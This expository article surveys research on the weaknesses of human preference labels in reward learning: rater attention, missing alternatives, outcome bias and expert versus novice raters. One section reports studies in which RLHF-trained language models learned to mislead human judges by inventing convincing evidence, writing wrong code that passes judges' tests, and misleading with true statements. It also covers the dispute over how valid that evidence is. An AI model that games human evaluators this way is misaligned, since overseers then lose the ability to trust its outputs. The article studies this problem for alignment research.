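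No set of scores could match all three percentages. The log odds, the number that goes into the logistic function, are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C. If each item had a single score, the log odds for A over C would be their sum, 2.4, but they are 0.4. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise among the three percentages, however many labels the program gets.

Counting majorities instead of fitting scores could give the right order here, but it requires many labels for the same pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that large-scale RLHF typically collects only one. Counting majorities also can't score answers that nobody has compared, which the reward function has to do.

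### What the labels leave open

A more flexible model wouldn't solve the problem, because it can't separate reward from attention using the labels. If raters pick one answer 73 times in 100, the true difference in reward may be 1 with attention of 1, 10 with attention of 0.1, or 0 with a default of 1 towards the longer answer. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit the data if the attention and defaults are free to vary. If the defaults are known to be zero, the labels do show which item in each pair is better, but not by how much. An agent needs the size of the difference to weigh a gamble against a safe action.

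Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose a program knows that two items differ by δ and only has to find out which is better, with at most a probability α of getting it wrong. Xing shows that the number of labels must be at least

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

For a difference of 1 and a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 4 labels when attention is 1, and at least about 324 when attention is 0.1. Simple methods need more. A majority vote, for example, would need 11 labels in the first case and roughly 1,100 in the second. When attention is 0, no number of labels is enough.

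The information in a label grows with the square of the rater's attention, so doubling attention is as useful as collecting four times as many labels. If raters are twice as attentive when they take three times as long, a developer learns more per hour by slowing them down.

The result also affects which comparisons to collect. Under the standard formula, a program learns most about the difference from a label when the choice is close to even, so it makes sense to seek out such comparisons. But if the split is even because nobody can see the difference, each label is nearly random.

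### Votes and reaction times

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. After removing ties and pairs with few votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. If votes depended only on a single quality score for each chatbot, the log odds of A beating C would equal the log odds of A beating B plus the log odds of B beating C, apart from chance. In the real votes, 4.2% of the variation in log odds didn't fit this pattern, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from single scores. Fewer than 1 in 100 simulations reached 4.2%.

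This is evidence against a single score, but only weak evidence about attention. The votes combine many people and prompts, so one chatbot might beat another mainly on coding questions and lose to a third mainly on poetry, even if every voter paid full attention. The effect is also small, since using a single score loses about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and some of that is chance. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer statistically significant.

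Xing's other case study uses an experiment in which the true differences are known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. Some people were six times as sensitive to the same difference as others. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but almost none about how much closer it was. Response time carried about 0.035 bits per trial about that. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

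People also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second of looking was associated with about the same shift in the odds as one more step of real difference between the bars, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

Xing suggests recording response times to help distinguish near-ties from large differences that raters missed. The bar task doesn't test this, because the bars' angles are in plain view even when the comparisons are close.

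There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that response times can distinguish a small difference from one that is hard to find. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that, in its model, a program that learns from labels alone can't adapt to every new type of rater, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. It uses the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person answers. The larger the reward difference, the faster the evidence builds. With labels of +1 and −1, the average label divided by the average response time is exactly twice the reward difference. But evidence would also build slowly if the difference were large but hard to find. The same division would then give the difference multiplied by the rater's attention, which the labels already showed. Response times should be more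 useful for spotting haste, because a rater who answers quickly and chooses each option equally often has probably set the threshold too low.

Response times from real raters have so far been disappointing. Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a set of comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers. The times didn't help, even though they were compared only within each person's work to allow for some people being faster. One possible reason is that raters also had to answer other questions about each pair, which made the timing less precise. Agreement between raters worked better. Treating a comparison as stronger when more of its four raters agreed raised the learned reward function's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points. But raters split on hidden differences as well as on close ones, so agreement doesn't distinguish the two either.

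### Evidence that raters pass over

Citations in chatbot answers give raters evidence that takes effort to use. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. For around 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.285), but they preferred answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). The analysis is correlational, so it can't show that the citations caused these preferences.

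By contrast, researchers judging scientific answers preferred those that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found this in 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. In a much smaller dataset, raters also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, a flaw that takes little effort to spot. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether raters noticed sources that failed to support a claim, which would require reading them.

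People notice large errors more often than small ones, but they still miss many large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 29% of the 2-point errors and 55% of the 4-point errors, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Raters may not even keep track of what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. People noticed only 9% of the swaps. One person chose a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

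This suggests that many choices left little impression. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the page displayed only one answer and people may have trusted the website more than their memory.

Wu also tested how mistaken labels affect a learned reward function. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score nearly destroyed what the program had learned, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest differences did much less damage. If inattentive raters make most of their mistakes on pairs that look close, those mistakes may do more damage than the same number spread randomly across all pairs. Inattention would do less damage than Wu's test, though, because it would make such labels random instead of reversing them all.

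### Three minutes to check a long story

So far, the agent has done nothing to make its errors harder to find. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes them harder to find. They trained language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after training. The people judged each answer as right or wrong instead of comparing pairs.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

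The team trained the models with automated rewards rather than the human judges' own judgements. For reading, one model's reward function was learned from people's earlier judgements of similar arguments, and another model's was learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

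| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | All judgements mistaken, before | All judgements mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

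After the models were trained, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. The paper's summary gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60% in each case. The rates count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

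The judges put in just as much effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Wrong programs from the trained coding model were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people don't spot. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors, of which raters catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 40%. If training removes every error that raters catch, 10 obvious and 60 subtle errors remain. Raters caught 65% of the original errors, but at the same rates they would catch only 47%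 of the remaining ones. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models' remaining errors fooled people far less often.

### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, and others cited it that way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. In training, the reading model got only about the first 500 tokens of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward functions didn't get the story at all. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward functions couldn't have recognised it, so training could teach the model little except to sound convincing.

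They then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes. With the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. Next, they gave the model and the reward function the full story, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they hid most of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

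Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real judges often can't check a long text. But having only three minutes to search a story is a different problem from never having seen it, and the original paper didn't mention the restriction. The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. In the programming experiment, about a third of the task descriptions were cut short, which is a milder version of the same problem, and nobody has rerun it with the full text.

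Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their critique leaves those results largely intact. Before any of the disputed training, people who had the whole story in front of them still approved at least 41% of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment on shopping advice. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead.

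How much extra time would help remains unknown. The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could find the evidence. But Wen and colleagues gave all their judges three minutes, and didn't test whether ten or thirty would have been enough to see through the trained model's arguments.

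## What must a rater know about alternatives that were not shown?

Raters given more time still learn nothing about options they weren't shown. A comparison ranks two items without establishing whether either is good, because the standard formula for the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between their rewards. Under this formula, raters would pick the better of two contract drafts 73% of the time whether the drafts' rewards were 2 and 1 or 10 and 9.

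That is harmless if the agent has to choose among options that raters have compared, but it matters if the agent could do something else. Suppose handing the job to a lawyer is worth 5. The agent should hand over the first job and keep the second, but it can't learn this from the labels, which are the same for both. Including the lawyer's draft in some comparisons would solve the problem, if the developer thinks to include it.

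Some systems let people reject both items. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes on pairs of chatbot answers, of which 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. If a program records "both are bad" votes as ties, it can't distinguish two poor answers from two good ones.

Ratings would show how good each item is, but people use rating scales very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgements of aesthetic quality. On its five-point scale, the harshest judge's scores averaged 2.30 and the most generous judge's averaged 3.65. One judge used the ends of the scale for 10% of items, while another used them for 81%. The same judges agreed more closely on the order of the items when they compared pairs than when they gave ratings. Ratings also distinguish poorly between items of similar quality, so *Selecting the Best Few with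 Human Evaluators* (2026) combines them with comparisons.

AI judges have similar trouble with close items. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model that scored answers separately gave both the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it was asked to choose between them, ties fell to 3.9% and its choices improved considerably. But a judge that nearly always picks a winner will do so even when both answers are useless.

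### What was the person choosing from?

A program can also be wrong about which alternatives a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and who never notices a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

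The options a person chooses among are called the choice set, written $C$. The paper uses Boltzmann choice, the general form of the standard formula, which covers choice sets of any size:

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $c$ is the option chosen, $r$ is its expected reward and β is again the person's reliability.

Suppose β is 1 and the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to prefer either pack, by a margin of 2. If it assumes the shopper saw both packs, one purchase of the flashy pack makes it 88% confident that the shopper prefers that pack. If it knew the shopper had noticed only the flashy pack, it would learn nothing from the purchase, because the shopper would have bought that pack either way.

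To find out which mistakes do the most harm, the team simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids with patches of lava. Each simulated person gave the best route in their choice set, while the program assumed a different set. The table shows how much return the robot lost on average because of the wrong assumption, across 24 cases of each kind of mistake.

| Was the best route in the person's choice set? | The program's mistake | Average loss |
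|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Did both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Did both | 2.059 |

A negative loss means the mistake happened to help. The median loss was 0 in every row, so the robot often behaved just as well despite the mistake, but in the worst case it lost 24.7.

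The paper proves that when the best route is available, the losses from leaving options out and from adding them cancel exactly. Suppose a person would choose the same route from set X as from set Y. If the robot loses 3 by assuming X when the truth is Y, it must gain 3 by assuming Y when the truth is X, so the average loss is zero when both situations are equally likely.

The largest losses occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the set that the program assumes. For example, a person might choose a draft worth 3 over a draft worth 1. If the program assumes that the rejected draft was worth 8, it will infer that the person prefers bad drafts. In one simulation, a person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The program assumed that shorter routes with less lava were also available, so it inferred that the person preferred long routes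 through lava.

The team also simulated a mistake that people might plausibly make. Because people often take "goal" to mean "end", the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so missed a route that avoided the lava but stopped elsewhere. The program treated this route as one the person had considered and rejected, and the robot lost 0.666 as a result.

The paper suggests assuming a choice set that is too large rather than too small, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. Assuming too large a set can still cause mistakes, as it did with the peanut robot. The simulations drew most choice sets at random, so they don't show how often each mistake would happen with real people.

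An ordinary comparison largely avoids the problem, because the rater chooses only between the two items on the screen. The problem returns if a developer also learns from everyday choices, such as which of ten suggested replies someone sent. The developer knows which replies were on the list, but not which ones the person read.

### Judging a value without knowing its range

A rater's judgement can depend on what else the rater knows, even when the program has an exact record of what the rater saw. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but those who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the intact one. A torn cover is obviously bad, but few people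 know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

Hsee argues that people struggle to judge a value on its own without knowing the best and worst values it could take. To test this, he asked 202 students to price CD players that differed in sound distortion and in how many discs they held. All the students knew that less distortion was better, but only some learned the best and worst distortion figures on the market. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices.

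| How students judged | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both, range unknown | $228 | $204 |
| Saw one, range unknown | $212 | $256 |
| Saw both, range known | $222 | $186 |
| Saw one, range known | $222 | $177 |

When students were not told the range, those who saw only one player valued the 20-disc model more highly, while those who saw both preferred the one with better sound. Adding one sentence about the range removed the disagreement.

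Hsee and colleagues then tested how much background knowledge people need. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw only one score.

| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
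| The worst is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only that higher was better gave all four scores similar ratings. Knowing the average helped students tell good scores from bad ones, but not good from excellent. Only students who knew the range gave clearly different ratings to all four.

These experiments support using comparisons, since each item gives the rater something to measure the other against. But the rater can't learn the range from two items. A rater who sees two applicants with scores of 1,100 and 1,200 knows which score is higher, but not that both are near the bottom. If the lower-scoring applicant has better references, the rater has to decide how much 100 points matter, which is hard without knowing the range.

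Side-by-side judgements aren't necessarily right either. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) asks whether judging options separately or judging them together is reliable. Chatbot users usually read one answer at a time, so a difference that raters notice only when they see two answers together may not matter to users. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored chatbot answers both individually and in pairs, and the two sets of scores disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that annotators focused on different qualities in each case.

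The choice of opponent can also affect how clearly an item wins. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Chatbot Arena votes between related models were more one-sided than a single score per model would predict. Those scores predicted that yi-large-preview would beat its sibling yi-large 55% of the time, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes. Related models may differ in fewer ways, which would make the better answer easier to spot. If so, a program that treats one-sided votes as evidence of a large difference in quality will overestimate the gap between siblings.

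### Judging a decision by its luck

Knowing the outcome can also mislead raters who are supposed to judge decisions. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor decided to operate. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Twenty students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had made the same decision with the same information.

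Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count in their judgments, but those seven still gave higher ratings after good outcomes.

Another experiment tested whether people also consider how the rejected option would have turned out. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300, and a fair roulette wheel would settle the gamble. Forty students rated his decision from −30 to 30. If he gambled, the average rating was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, it was 15.1 when he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 when he would have won. The students already knew the odds, so they learned nothing from the result about whether he had chosen well.

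*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. One likely reason is that each person saw only one outcome, whereas the original students rated both versions and many remembered and repeated their first answer. The bias also appeared among people who said outcomes shouldn't matter.

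Suppose an agent takes a risk that gains 1 point in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 1,000 points in the other. On average it loses about 9 points, so doing nothing would be better. A rater who judges by results will still approve of the risk in 99 clips out of 100, and a program that treats those labels as judgements of the decision will learn to take the risk.

This is a good reason to hide outcomes from raters who know the odds when the developer wants them to judge the decision. Seeing later consequences still helps raters who would otherwise forecast badly, and Baron and Hershey agree that outcomes are useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew.

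### What the rater has come to expect

A rater who watches an agent for a while also starts to compare its current behaviour with its past behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues demonstrated this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, participants used a slider to give the dog feedback ranging from praise and treats to scolding and a mild electric shock, which the team scored from 50 to −50.

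The team programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, each participant saw either a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog that took a long way round, or a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long way round, and whether people on average praised or punished its first step depended on what the dog had done before. The average score for that step was 9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. The difference between the last two groups could be chance, but both differed clearly from the first.

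MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback with a version of the advantage that measures an action against the agent's current habits instead of the best achievable result:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent behaves as usual, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and then behaves as usual. Suppose three routes are worth 4, 6 and 8. For the middle route, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is +2 when the agent usually takes the worst route, but falls to −2 once it usually takes the best one.

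If feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, a program that treats it as a fixed reward will receive contradictory information as the agent improves. Praise for good behaviour also fades towards zero once the behaviour becomes a habit. MacGlashan and colleagues report that this fading could make an agent trained with an earlier method unlearn what it had learned. Their own method, COACH, uses the feedback to adjust the agent's behaviour directly, and they used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents learning from raw images in Minecraft.

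Comparisons should suffer less from this problem. When two segments start in the same state and the rater expects the same of both agents, the expectation cancels out. It still affects judgments of whether an answer is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports a rise in "both are bad" votes and attributes part of it to voters' rising standards. That part is what remains after accounting for measured changes in prompts, models and the website's interface, so unmeasured changes could also explain it.

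### What would have happened without the AI?

Sometimes the missing alternative is the same task done without AI. Anyone who says an assistant saved them time is comparing how long the task took with how long they imagine it would have taken without the assistant. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measured how well experienced programmers make this comparison.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the team randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After the study, they believed AI had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. Outside experts in economics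 had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning 38%.

If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, a 19% slowdown means it took 119 minutes with AI. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The developers were experts judging their own work and had just done similar tasks with and without AI, but they never did the same task twice. The study had few participants and didn't ask anyone to compare two pieces of AI behaviour, but it is still a reason to be wary of relying on raters' judgements of whether an AI system helped.

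The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include a 9% slowdown, but the team thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helped most.

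Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity across 718 firms, although some of the gains from agents did not reach the finished software because code review slowed. By November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

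People's estimates also depend on which alternative they imagine. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. AI seems to have saved a lot of time compared with building the dashboard by hand, but if it isn't important to the project, the researcher probably wouldn't have built it without AI.

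## Do experts give better comparisons than novices?

Someone who knows the range of exam scores or the usual traps in a contract ought to give better labels than someone who doesn't. To test this, researchers need a standard for "better". They can check a label against a known reward function, an expert's label, what happened later, or the opinion of the person the work was for, and the result can depend on which standard they choose.

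In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared pairs of animated segments of a simulated robot arm trying to open a window. Above each animation they could see its return, calculated from the simulator's own reward function. Yet in some pairs most of them chose the segment with the lower return, because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

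These labels are mistakes when judged against the reward function, which engineers wrote. At each step, the robot's reward depends on how far open the window is and how close the hand is to the handle, so a robot that holds a nearly open window still can outscore one that is neatly opening a closed window. A volunteer who judges by something like regret would prefer the neat opening, and would arguably be right.

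Using experts' labels as the standard causes a different problem, because novices can then at best match the experts. Checking judgments against later outcomes avoids this, but experts don't always do well on that test. For example, the programmers in METR's 2025 study misjudged whether AI had saved them time.

### Translators and crowdworkers

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared professional translators with crowdworkers as raters of machine translation. Both groups saw the same passages in the same display and used the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. They rated translations of 1,418 English passages into German and 2,000 Chinese passages into English, with ten versions of each passage. People had written two or three of the versions, and leading systems of 2020 had produced the rest. There were 276 crowdworkers for English to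 German and 70 for Chinese to English, with six professionals for each language pair.

| Translation into German | Crowd's average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation, heavily reworded | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd's averages for the ten versions all fell within half a point of each other, while the professionals' averages were spread over nearly two points. The professionals also ranked the reworded version, in which linguists had moved as far as they could from the original phrasing, above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easier to check. For Chinese, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the human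 translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked that human translation second.

To decide who was right, the team asked other professionals to mark every error, with 5 penalty points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. The human translations had the fewest points in both languages. These marks also come from experts, but anyone who reads the source and target languages can check a marked error against the original.

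The crowdworkers probably struggled because they judged mainly by how the English read. In the translations from Chinese, the machines lost only 1.1 times as many points as people for fluency, but 1.5 times as many for accuracy, so anyone judging mainly by fluency would have seen little difference between them. Freitag and colleagues didn't record how the crowdworkers reached their scores, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

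The paper also analyses ratings from an annual translation contest. For Chinese, the contest's crowd raters tended to give higher ratings where professionals had counted more errors. But the crowd raters compared each translation with a human translation, not with the Chinese original, so their poor results may have been due as much to not seeing the original as to a lack of expertise.

### Trained writers and general readers

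Counting errors can't settle whether experts compare fiction better than novices do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers trained in leading American writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short excerpts in the style of well-known authors. Each pair had one excerpt by a trained writer and one by a chatbot, and the readers didn't know which was which. Some chatbots were given only instructions and examples, while others had received further training on the author's complete works.

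| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| As better writing, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| As better writing, further training | 58% | 70% |
| As closer to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| As closer to the author's style, further training | 74% | 80% |

The "instructions only" figures are the paper's odds ratios converted into percentages. They show that general readers and trained writers disagreed about quality. A program that learned from the general readers would rate these chatbots' writing above that of trained writers, and one that learned from the trained writers would rate it below. After the further training, both groups leaned towards the AI's writing.

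Further training had removed most of the habits that give AI text away. Detection software flagged 97% of the "instructions only" excerpts as AI text, but only 3% of those produced after further training. The higher an "instructions only" excerpt scored on the detector, the less the trained writers liked it, whereas general readers didn't mark such excerpts down. Measurable features of style, mainly clichés, explained only about 16% of the writers' reaction, so they were also noticing other things.

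The trained writers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the trained writers' agreement about the quality of the "instructions only" pairs was 0.41, and the general readers' was 0.08. One general reader's label is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

But agreement doesn't prove that the writers were right. They had learned their taste in similar programmes, and they had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own. If a developer wants a system to please the general public, the general readers' labels may be better, even though they are noisy.

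Other studies show a similar split. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two in which average readers favored AI text and one in which literary experts favored professional writers. Since these studies used different texts and AI systems, they can't show how much of the split is due to expertise.

### Who can tell whether a reply was comforting?

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models judged the same 200 conversations, in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. For each conversation, the judges answered up to nine questions from a pool of 21, such as whether the helper gave advice or dismissed the other person's feelings.

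The median agreement between experts was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The crowd's agreement with the experts was 0.33. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, had an agreement of 0.60 with the experts, about the same as they had with each other.

The crowdworkers were also more generous, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The experts thought a helper who wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different" was brushing the problem aside, while one crowdworker thought the same words validated the other person's emotions. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the helper had validated the person's feelings or shown understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this way. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap, because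 averaging cancels random errors but not a tendency to rate generously that the raters share.

So far the standard has been the experts' own view. But one of the questionnaires asked how a reply would make the person with the problem feel, and the natural standard for that is the person's own answer. The crowd came closer than the experts to these people's own answers on six of the questionnaire's nine questions, with a median agreement of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

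Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd's agreement with the people seeking support may be less impressive than it looks. Both groups may have given high ratings to be kind, in which case their ratings would match even if the crowd had understood nothing. Still, the experts' score of 0.11 is barely better than chance. A developer who wants to know whether a reply made someone feel understood would do better to ask that person than these experts.

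### Novices who guide a robot

Novices can be useful without matching experts, especially if the training method limits the harm from their mistakes. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) used crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guide robots that practised by themselves. The crowdworkers saw two states and said which was closer to a given goal.

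The program uses these labels only to decide where the robot should explore. It collects states the robot has visited and uses the robot's records to discard those it probably can't reach from its present position. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that the labels place nearer the goal. If the robot sets out for one place and arrives at another, the program stores the attempt as an example of how to get to the place it reached, so the robot still learns from it.

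The rater in the corridor who didn't know about the tunnel would say that square 5 is closer to the charger than square 1, because they imagine distances of 2 and 6 steps. If the program could choose only between those two squares, it would still send the robot to square 1 about 2 times in 100. From there the robot might find the tunnel by chance, reach the charger and learn the route. A robot trained on a reward function inferred from the same labels would instead avoid the tunnel permanently.

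Balsells and colleagues trained robots successfully in simulation and in the real world. Their results show that crowdworkers can be good enough for this job, but not that they are as good as roboticists. The job suits crowdworkers because most people can see whether a block is nearer to its target, and the goal itself doesn't depend on their labels.

### Experts who disagree

Hiring experts doesn't give a developer a single standard either. In Freitag and colleagues' study, two groups of professionals largely agreed on which translation systems were better, but the correlation between their scores on single passages was only about 0.5. Among the six professionals who marked errors in the translations from Chinese, the average penalty ranged from 3.50 for the most lenient to 6.27 for the strictest.

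Strictness does little harm in a comparison, because a strict translator marks down both versions. But translators still disagree about which version is better, and reward learning depends on these individual judgements. Freitag and colleagues estimated that professionals would have to mark 951 passages per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese to reproduce the full study's ranking fairly closely.

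Writing down their criteria may not be enough for experts to settle their differences. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such criteria help a program predict an expert's scores. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The team then tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores exactly.

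With no information about the expert, the model was right 34% of the time for the easiest expert to predict and 2% for the hardest. Adjusting it with a few examples and a description of the expert's background improved its accuracy for eight of the nine experts. Adding the expert's own written criteria reduced accuracy for seven of them, in one case by 13 percentage points.

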